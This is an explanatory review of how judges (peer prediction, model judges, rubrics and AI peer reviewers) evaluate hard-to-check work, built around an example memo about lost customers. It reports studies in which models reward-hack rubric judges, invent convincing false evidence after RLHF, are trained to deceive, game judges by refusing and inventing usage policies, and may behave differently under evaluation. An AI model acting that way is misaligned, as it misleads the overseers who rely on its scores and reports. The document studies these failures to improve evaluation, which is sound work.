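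Suppose that two judges read carefully and each calls half of the memos good. They agree on 80% of shared memos. On unrelated memos they would agree $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 50\%$ of the time, so their score is the difference, 0.3. Two other judges skip the reading and call a memo good if it is longer than the median. They agree on every shared memo and on 50% of unrelated ones, so they score 0.5, which is higher than the score of the judges who read carefully.

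*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that better formulas for rewarding judges won't remove this problem. Its theorem covers any scheme that relies only on the judges' reports, works for three or more judges, and doesn't require its designer to know in advance how their impressions are distributed. For every such scheme, there are situations in which all the judges do better by reporting something they can observe with little effort than by reading. In peer grading, the paper's motivating example, students mark each other's essays and could report on length, formatting or grammatical errors, which every student can see at a glance.

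A scheme pays judges based only on the pattern of their reports, and a given pattern could come from reading an analysis carefully or from glancing at its length. If both methods produce identical patterns, the scheme must pay the same for each, even though glancing at the length takes less effort.

This result shows what can happen, not what usually will. If careful readers agree often enough, and no signal that takes less effort produces as much agreement, careful reading can still earn judges the most. Gao and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on peer prediction as mixed, with participants reporting truthfully in some studies and settling on uninformative reports in another. A firm would have trouble telling which case it was in, because reports based on length can look just like reports based on quality.

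Their remedy is to give the scheme limited access to ground truth. A trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, marks a random share $p$ of the items, and the scheme scores judges on those items by their agreement with the evaluator's marks. For the other items, the scheme can either apply a peer-prediction score or pay every judge a fixed amount, regardless of what their peers report.

Suppose a senior analyst rereads a fraction $p$ of the memos. On those memos, a careful judge scores 0.3 against the senior analyst's verdict and a judge who goes by length scores 0. Reading a memo takes effort equivalent to 0.06 points. If judges get a fixed amount for each unchecked memo, reading is worthwhile when $0.3p > 0.06$, so the senior analyst has to reread just over one memo in five. If judges get the peer score for unchecked memos, careful judges net $0.3 - 0.06 = 0.24$ per memo, and judges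 who coordinate on length get $0.5(1-p)$. Reading is then better for the group only if the senior analyst rereads more than 52% of the memos.

In this example, adding peer prediction more than doubles the need for trusted marks. Gao and colleagues prove that, under conditions they consider natural, none of the applicable peer-prediction schemes they knew of reduces that need. With a fixed reward, it is enough that each judge individually does better by marking honestly, but with a peer score, honest marking must also be more rewarding than coordinating with the other judges. They had already used a system with fixed rewards in a large class over three years, and report that it worked well.

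A teaching assistant's mark counts as ground truth here because the model assumes that it is noisy but unbiased. That assumption is plausible for homework with a marking scheme, but more doubtful for the memo about lost customers, which overlooked a payment provider that was rejecting stored cards. If the senior analyst would overlook this problem too, the firm ends up paying its judges to make the same mistake.

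### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer $A_t$ with and without seeing another model's answer $A_s$. The model that wrote $A_s$ earns

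$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t),$$

or the amount by which its answer helped the expert predict the other one. The expert never needs to know which answer is correct.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training with rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model acting as an ordinary judge. In separate tests, ordinary judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest from deceptive answers when the deceptive models were 5–20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who can't solve the case alone and has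 to rely on testimony, so misleading testimony makes the juror's predictions noticeably worse.

These results are impressive for a method that uses no true answers. Qiu and colleagues could measure its performance because their 37,079 questions had known answers, which they hid from the method. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical subjects, 0.75 in physics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect the method works better in science and mathematics because models hold more similar background beliefs about those subjects, which is closer to what the theory assumes. A firm that used the method on business memos wouldn't know which of these correlations applied.

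The theory also assumes that participants don't collude. In one test with four participants, a 7-billion-parameter expert penalised a lone deceiver but rewarded deception once at least half of the participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert still favoured honesty with two deceivers and gave mixed results with three. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistake without colluding, and the theorems don't protect against an honest error that every participant shares.

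In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), each model ranks a shuffled, anonymous set of the models' answers, including its own. The rankings show which answers the models collectively prefer, but someone has to compare them with another measure to learn whether those answers are the right ones.

### Certifying that two agents use a word alike

Agreement is much better evidence when the question is whether two systems use a word the same way. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, start from the example of one AI agent telling another to "flag high-risk cases". If the sender uses "high-risk" more broadly than the receiver, the instruction fails without either noticing.

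Their protocol shows both agents the same observable events, such as a set of posts on a website, and asks whether a term applies to each one. Each agent can agree, disagree or stay neutral, and a public ledger records the verdicts so that third parties can recheck them. The protocol certifies the term if two conditions hold. Both agents must take a side on a large enough share of the events where at least one does, and an upper bound on the true rate at which they contradict each other, among events where both take a side, must be below a threshold. For important decisions, the agents then use only certified terms.

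The protocol uses the Wilson score bound,

$$u = \frac{c + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 + z\sqrt{c\left(1-\tfrac{c}{k}\right) + \tfrac{1}{4}z^2}}{k + z^2},$$

where $z$ is about 1.645 for 95% confidence. If the agents never contradict each other, then $c = 0$ and the square root is just $z/2$. The numerator becomes $z^2$, and the bound simplifies to

$$u = \frac{z^2}{k + z^2}.$$

Setting $u \le 0.05$ gives $k \ge 19z^2 \approx 51.4$, so 52 comparisons are enough if there are no contradictions. If there is one, 87 are needed. The Wilson bound is an approximation and is slightly too lenient here. A term with a true contradiction rate of 5% has about a 7% chance ($0.95^{52}$), not 5%, of producing no contradictions in 52 comparisons. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 59 comparisons.

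Schoenegger and colleagues simulated pairs of agents with six colour terms and a little random noise in their verdicts.

| Difference between the agents | Disagreement using all terms | Disagreement using certified terms | Average number of certified terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderate | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| High | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The large improvement in the last row is less useful than it looks because the protocol certified no terms in 95 of the 100 runs with high divergence, which left the agents nothing to disagree about. Certifying nothing is correct when agents have unrelated vocabularies, but it doesn't help them communicate. When one agent's usage changed partway through a simulation, disagreement on the certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%, until a new audit removed the affected term.

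They also tried the protocol on two versions of a small language model that they had trained to apply different content-moderation policies. Of six terms, "benign" and "sensitive" passed, and "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. Disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6%. The test used 50 new events, so if each event gave one comparison for each of the two certified terms, 2.6% amounts to two or three disagreements. The test shows that the protocol runs on real models but gives little evidence of how well it works.

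The protocol assumes that agents give the same verdicts during certification as they would later. Schoenegger and colleagues argue that gaming the protocol would take several steps of planning, which they thought was probably beyond current systems, and they suggest random audit times for more capable ones. They didn't test this. They also list agents behaving differently under evaluation as one reason why agents' meanings drift apart, so the assumption may fail in the cases where people would want a certificate.

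Even with honest agents, a certificate for "sound analysis" wouldn't show that the agents can recognise a sound analysis. Suppose two agents review the same 52 memos, and both call a memo sound if its figures match the cited sources, without looking for missing explanations. They agree on all 52 and the term passes, but both would approve the memo about lost customers.

If two judges are each wrong about 20% of memos and their errors are independent, they disagree on $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$. If they are wrong about the same 20%, they never disagree. As with two programs written from the same description, a low rate of disagreement is reassuring only if there is reason to think the judges make different mistakes.

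The protocol is still useful for checking whether agents agree on how to apply a term. If two agents can't agree on which memos are "sound", a firm shouldn't let one of them pass that verdict to the other. But the shared event for "sound analysis" is only the memo's text, so it includes nothing like the load reading that anyone can compare with verdicts of "server overloaded".

### How many true labels a model judge can save

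A developer might have experts check whether 1,000 of a model's answers are correct, then use a cheap model judge on a million more, hoping that the judge will reduce the number of expensive expert labels needed.

Even an unlimited number of raw verdicts from a judge is not enough to measure a model's accuracy. Suppose the judge correctly classifies 80% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect ones. If the tested model is right 80% of the time, the judge will pass $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of its answers. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the judge will pass 38%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proves that the raw pass rate is unbiased at every level of model accuracy only if the judge is perfect. Correcting the bias requires true labels, and more of them when the judge is weaker.

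A standard correction adds the judge's average error on the labelled answers to its average verdict on the others. If $s$ is the true score of an answer (1 if correct, 0 if not) and $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's verdict, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j),$$

with $N$ cheap verdicts in the first sum and $n$ labelled answers in the second. A larger $N$ makes the first sum as precise as one likes, but the precision of the second depends on $n$.

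Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can save. They show that with the best weighting, the judge multiplies the effective number of true labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and that no other unbiased method does better with randomly sampled labels. Their main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model answers correctly. In that case $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the labels, however many verdicts it gives. In the example with 80% throughout, $\rho^2$ is about 0.26 and the factor is 1.36. The developer would need about 735 labels instead of 1,000.

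High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee that a judge is informative. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a judge passes 95% of its answers at random. The judge's verdicts match the truth 90.5% of the time and its pass rate equals the model's accuracy, but it provides no information about whether any particular answer is right and doesn't reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed to evaluate the model.

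Judges can also rank better models below worse ones. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and two stronger models are right wherever the judge is right. The first model is 85% accurate, so it disagrees with the judge on 5% of the questions and scores 95% when graded against the judge's answers. The second is 95% accurate, so it disagrees on 15% and scores 85%. Every question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong lowers the model's score. Similarly, a judge who believed that the price rise explained the lost customers would mark down the one analyst who found the rejected cards.

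In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that judges with yes/no verdicts stayed below a factor of two, often well below it, except when leading models judged a far weaker one. Judges that gave probabilities did somewhat better, but also stayed below two for models about as good as themselves. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that comparing two models is more fragile than measuring one, because a correction that suits one model's answers may not suit the other's.

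The theorem has an important exception when judging is easier than doing. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit rises from two to four. Christiano's view that checking is easier than doing would make a practical difference here. The theorem also applies to human judges, so a crowd of untrained readers is subject to the same limit if its majority verdict is less accurate than the work it rates.

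All these calculations start from a sample of true labels. For claims like the 8% figure in the memo, a firm can get such a sample by counting customers in the billing records, and a model judge might then increase the sample's effective size. The firm has no true labels for the soundness of whole memos, so it has no sample to enlarge and can't estimate the judge's bias.

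## Experiments on people and models that judge written work

The firm can't estimate how often its judges are wrong about memos, but researchers can study judges on tasks with known answers or have a stronger judge score the same work. Many of their experiments concern training. When developers train a model to get high scores from a judge, the model often learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

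### People judging under time limits

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate sample answers, and a reward model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice.

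The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model answered a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program that could be checked with tests, 34 on average. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the story. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the ability to run it. Nobody told the judges whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

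| Task and training reward | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on ratings for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

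RLHF raised the judges' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The judges kept up their effort, with readers using their full three minutes in both conditions and students spending slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, and its wrong programs could pass every test that a student wrote.

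Wen and colleagues presented this as something that standard RLHF does unintentionally, but later work seriously weakened that claim. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the code. During training, the software cut each story to 482 tokens, and by GPT-4o's estimate this left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. The main model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could reward little except persuasiveness.

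Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer main model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer main model but again shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because real raters also lack time to read long sources, but the 2024 paper doesn't mention this.

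The critics seem right that the experiment provides little evidence about RLHF done properly. It still shows that people can become worse at spotting errors when a model has trained against a judge without the relevant facts. Someone judging the memo that blames a price rise for lost customers is in a similar position, because they haven't seen the payment logs that show rejected cards.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

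Developers now often use a rubric and a model judge in place of human ratings. Someone, often another model, first writes criteria for a task and gives each a weight. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers, and the judge decides which criteria each answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these decisions into a score between 0 and 1:

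$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so an answer earns credit for avoiding them.

The last step is the policy update. A common method compares each answer with the others that the policy wrote for the same task:

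$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If all the answers to a task get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that task.

The table shows the results of applying an invented rubric to four versions of the memo. The second version adds one sentence to the original: "Losses often rise in spring, but rarely by this much." The fourth gives the rejected cards as the cause and cites the payment logs, but makes no prediction.

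| Criterion | Weight | Original memo | With the sentence about spring | Blames price without evidence | Found the rejected cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States how many customers left and when | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cites evidence for the main cause | 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Discusses another possible cause | 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Predicts what would reduce losses | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
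| Gives a figure that the billing records contradict | −2 | No | No | No | No |
| **Score** | | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| **Advantage** | | −0.12 | 1.27 | −1.50 | 0.35 |

The rubric helps by ranking the memo without evidence last, but the update most strongly favours the memo with the sentence about spring, which gives the wrong explanation. Every yes and no in the table is correct, so a better judge wouldn't change the ranking. A criterion such as "checks whether the new payment provider rejected cards" would change it, but only someone who already suspected the payment provider would write that criterion.

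### What policies learn from their judges

Real judges also make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies, which played no part in training, then rescored the answers with the same rubrics.

At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share (by weight) of the criteria newly credited by the training judge was rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. Training with the weaker judge therefore produced mostly gains that the panel rejected, and training with the stronger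 judge still produced some.

The training judges made three main kinds of mistake. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted passages on the right topic that lacked the required claim. A judge making the first kind of mistake might pass a memo on the criterion "discusses another possible cause and rules it out with data" when the memo discusses the cause but doesn't rule it out. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

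Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no second judge. They showed the policy the rubric and measured how much this changed the probability it gave to its own answers. This change should shrink as the policy learns the rubric's requirements. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, at about the time the panel's scores stopped rising, although the training judge's scores continued to rise.

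Using a stronger judge didn't fix the rubrics. Strong models that used the rubric preferred the answers of the policy trained with the stronger judge, but strong models without the rubric preferred the original model's answers. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but the judges without a rubric rated them lower for factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. These judges were also models, so their preference doesn't prove that the answers got worse. But it would be expected if most criteria reward an answer for including something, as the criterion about another possible cause does.

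Judges usually have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a bias they chose themselves. An ordinary model judge scored each answer, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a certain format, a blessing or self-praise. They tested four features on two datasets.

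In six of the eight cases, the policy learned to collect the bonus, and the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised this to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In the other two cases, the policy never exploited the bonus, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced the feature by chance.

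Exploitation also started sooner when the feature tended to appear in answers that were already good. If the same is true of memos, citations could be exploited early, because good memos tend to have them.

### When the reference judge is fooled

All these experiments use another model to measure quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls its stronger judge "gold" but says that it isn't ground truth, and argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove a growing gap between their scores. That is correct, but a judge's bias can also grow as the policy changes, and if both judges share that bias, the gap may not show it.

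In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, and used the small judges to train policies. The policies' gold-standard scores eventually fell when the small judges gave a score immediately, but were very high when the small judges reasoned first.

Liu, Yu and colleagues then read the answers and found that the trained models had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and declare the refusal appropriate. This worked even though the judges' instructions already included a rule to guard against attempts to game the score. The trick also worked on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. In the benchmark's creative-writing part, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked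 above much more capable models.

Anyone who read a few of these stories would presumably notice that they weren't stories. Reading a few memos offers less protection, because a bad memo is harder to spot.

The choice of judge matters even when policies don't do anything so blatant. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with five different judges, using the same rubrics. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The gap between the best and worst judges was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one.

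Some of the judges also encouraged long answers. After training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training. Mahmoud and colleagues got good results with the same model as their stronger judge, but they had it decide on each criterion separately. In this experiment, it gave one overall rating after reading the whole rubric. That might explain the difference, although the experiments differed in other ways too. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a penalty for length nearly eliminated the overlong answers without lowering the score.

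Liu, Harrington and colleagues found that averaging two judges' scores didn't beat using the better judge alone. Results improved when they also ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most. Their best combination, which also gave more weight to confident judges, scored 0.364 on HealthBench, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. But GPT-4o-mini, which graded this test, was also one of the training judges. On science questions with known answers, the score rose only from 40.6% to 41.2%. Disagreement between judges is a useful sign that a score is unreliable, though it doesn't reveal mistakes they share.

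### Whether a cheap judge is good enough

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) make the most optimistic claim about model judges, that training is "robust to erroneous rewards". They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using a range of judges. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, three expensive models that took no part in training, then scored the results.

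One of the cheap judges, Gemma 4 26B, cost \$0.45 per thousand graded tasks, compared with \$133.20 for Opus. On average, policies trained with Gemma finished one point out of 100 behind those trained with the best judge available, and achieved 95% of the possible improvement. Choosing the cheapest judge that agreed with the reference at least 80% of the time gave 82% of the possible improvement on average, but only 46% on one of the medical tests.

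However, a cheap judge isn't necessarily a bad one. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement with the expensive judges on a scale from 0 to 1, and on hard medical questions Gemma 4 26B reached 0.76. A much weaker judge reached 0.54, and the smallest policy trained with it scored well below its level before training. These results are compatible with Mahmoud's finding that a weak judge does harm.

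A judge's agreement with the expensive judges also did not reliably predict how well it would work in training. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.37 on one medical test, against 0.46 for the policy trained with Grok. This may be partly because the researchers measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, while a judge used in training has to rank answers from a policy that has had time to adapt to that judge.

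The main problem with this experiment as evidence about quality is that the final scores are also model verdicts. Policies trained with cheap judges can satisfy expensive judges almost as well as policies trained with the other judges in the comparison, but this doesn't show that they give better medical or legal advice. Plesner and colleagues say that agreement with their reference judges doesn't establish correctness and that the judges may share biases. They also never trained a policy with the expensive judges, so they can't say whether that would have worked better.

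Two experts in rubric data reviewed 50 of Opus's verdicts on HealthBench criteria and found no errors. If the 50 were a random sample, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. The experts also checked only whether answers met the criteria, not whether meeting them makes an answer good. Mahmoud's judges with and without rubrics disagreed on that second question.

A firm could use this result to save money if it already trusts an expensive judge. If it doesn't know whether to trust that judge, it still needs true labels, and Dorner's theorem limits how many of those labels a judge can replace.

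### What rubrics do well

Rubrics still make a judge's mistakes easier to identify than an overall verdict does. It is hard to tell what a judge got wrong from a score of six out of ten, but if the judge says that a memo "discusses another possible cause", anyone can look for the passage. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria into kinds of mistake because each verdict was about one stated criterion. Developers can also screen judges for weaknesses before training. To help them do so, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which known flaws in a judge a policy goes on to exploit.

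Code can check some criteria without a judge's opinion. In Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, and code compares it with the correct value. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. A model judge handles the remaining criteria. If an answer fails an essential criterion, its reward is zero, however well it does on the others.

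The method also bars developers from presenting a judgement as a fact, for example by asking the extracting model whether the answer "correctly describes the picture" and then having code check that the model's output is "true".

Yu and colleagues tested this on 15 benchmarks of questions about images. With three sets of training data, average scores rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2, compared with training that checks only the final answer. These gains are small, but they are stronger evidence of real improvement than a judge's preference, because the benchmarks have correct answers. In the memo, code could check the 8% figure this way, but not the cause of the losses.

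Experts can help with the remaining criteria. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to rewrite questions so that a search system finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into four weighted criteria, such as keeping the question's intent and its names and numbers. Before training, they checked the rubric's scores against held-out expert ratings. They then combined the rubric with a second score that was higher when the search returned passages containing a known answer.

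This improved a standard measure of search success by up to 6% over pass/fail rewards. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the experts, because the combined reward also gave the policy more to learn from. It distinguished between the policy's attempts in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass/fail reward. The held-out ratings are also only a modest test of the rubric, because they came from the same sample of about 100 rewrites.

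Even so, the design is good because whether a search finds the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the query. A firm could copy the first half of the design by having senior analysts grade 100 old memos and explain their grades, but it would struggle to copy the second half.

Good human work can also guide training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model to write stories that a model judge would prefer to human ones. With the judge as the only reward, the stories won more comparisons but became less varied and less like human writing. The researchers then added a second model that learned to tell human stories from machine-written ones, and rewarded the first model for fooling it. The stories became more varied and human-like, and their win rate rose from 2% to 22% according to a different, stronger judge. A firm could use its best old memos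 in the same way, but the new memos might then have the same gaps as the old ones.

### A mechanical count next to an unvalidated judge

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a system that stops AI agents from overwriting one another's changes to shared text. Khan measures one property by machine and another with a judge. For the first, Khan counts a conflict when two agents read the same version and both save changes, the second without rereading the text after the first saves. The server can detect this from the record of requests, without anyone reading the text. In one test, it found that the agents' views of the shared text had diverged in 590 of 639 saves with the protection off, and in none of 638 with it on.

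Earlier drafts defined a conflict as a final state "outside every valid goal trajectory". Reviewers objected that this was circular, because there is no agreed way to decide which trajectories are valid. Khan switched to the mechanical definition and treated the coherence of the final text as a separate question for a model judge.

One of the two measures can improve while the other gets worse. When several agents wrote in the same document, the judge found contradictions in every final text with the protection on and in 85.6% with it off. Khan attributes this to preserving every agent's contribution, which also preserves the contradictions between them.

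Khan acknowledges that no human has validated the judge's coherence ratings. A human annotator did check the judge on a much narrower question, whether an agent had used a particular piece of text, and agreed with it on 97% of the 93 clear cases. Even on that question, two model judges agreed only moderately with each other. If the coherence ratings were wrong, the conflict counts would be unaffected, but Khan's advice against using the system for shared writing would lose much of its support.

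## Experiments with a known answer built in

Nobody had validated the coherence ratings in Khan's study, but a researcher could test the kind of judge that produced them by inserting contradictions into finished texts and counting how many it finds. This would make part of a semantic task checkable, because the researcher would know the right answers in advance. Other experiments do the same by simulating data, using questions that specialists have already settled, or altering data in ways that should leave the conclusion unchanged.

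### Planted errors

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about academic publishing, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, so a few careless reviewers can't explain the low averages. But the averages may understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who finds a fatal error has little reason to list the rest.

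Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review the papers. His first set of errors was too easy, so he made a harder set by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. GPT-5.5, the best single system, found 71 of the new errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure they took. None of the reviews raised the possibility of unreported measures.

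These deletions resemble the omission in the memo about lost customers, which never mentioned the rejected cards. The memo's omission is harder to catch because a general checklist can remind reviewers to look for undisclosed measures but not for a faulty payment provider.

Combining reviewers also helped in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Their best system caught 71.6% of planted errors across eight subject areas, and six models together caught 83.3%. But combining reviewers also means more comments to read. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments on ten papers, counting duplicates, and he didn't measure how many were right.

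Some experiments found much lower detection rates. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion, and the best AI reviewer mentioned the error in 27% of them. In *FLAWS* (2025), GPT-5 identified 39.1% of errors that invalidated a paper's key claims, even with ten guesses per paper. These rates may be lower because the errors were harder to find, the models were weaker than Litvak's best, or both.

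Planted errors may also differ from the ones researchers actually make. For *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 91 errors from 83 published papers, using only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models tested, found 21.1% of the errors, but only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched an error on the list.

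*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer systems on 29 of these errors, all in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% in a single pass. Google's tool, which divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. The paper lists these results beside o3's 21.1%, which exaggerates the progress because o3's figure covers every type of error, including duplicated images. o3 had found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors at least once in four attempts. The paper acknowledges that it also used a more flexible grader.

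Another disadvantage of documented errors is that a model may have read about the retraction in training or may find it online. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that a reviewer can't look up a planted error.

### False alarms and clean reviews

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They also gave the AI reviewers clean copies, and for most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems reported in those copies were clearly false.

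This looks far better than o3's record, but the two studies counted false alarms differently. Son and colleagues counted every reported problem that wasn't on their list as false. Zubeldia and colleagues had models and software assess each reported problem, and counted only the clearly false ones. Their system, Skepthical, reported 106 problems in the clean astrophysics papers, and three were judged clearly false. Under Son's rule, all 106 would count as false, because nobody had planted any errors in those copies. Son and colleagues thought their papers were very unlikely to contain errors beyond the listed ones. If the assessments of Skepthical's reports are right, ordinary papers contain many unlisted problems, and o3's 6.1% may be too low.

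Those assessments are open to question too. Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to check every system's mathematical objections, which could favour Skepthical. They compared the detection results with a human's judgement for only one paper.

Detection rates and false alarm rates together determine how reassuring a clean review is. Suppose half of a firm's memos contain one serious error, and a reviewer flags 70% of those and 10% of the sound ones. Faulty memos that pass make up 15% of all memos and sound memos that pass make up 45%, so a memo that passes still has a 25% chance of being faulty. If the errors are all omissions and the reviewer flags those memos no more often than sound ones, the chance stays at 50%.

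The experiments also provide little evidence about whether a paper is worth reading. Zubeldia and colleagues left out novelty and significance because these generally lack a clear ground truth. A reviewer could find every planted error in a memo without noticing that the memo answers the wrong question.

Errors in AI-written reports may be harder to find than planted ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that when developers train a system to win human approval, its remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A detection rate measured on planted errors would then overstate the share of real errors that reviewers catch.

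### Simulated data

In a simulation, the researcher writes the rules and therefore knows how many customers would have left at the old price. For example, a program could generate records for 50,000 customers, of whom 3% leave for ordinary reasons, 1% because of a price rise and 4% because their cards were rejected. An analyst who receives only the records and attributes five percentage points to the price rise overstates its effect by four points.

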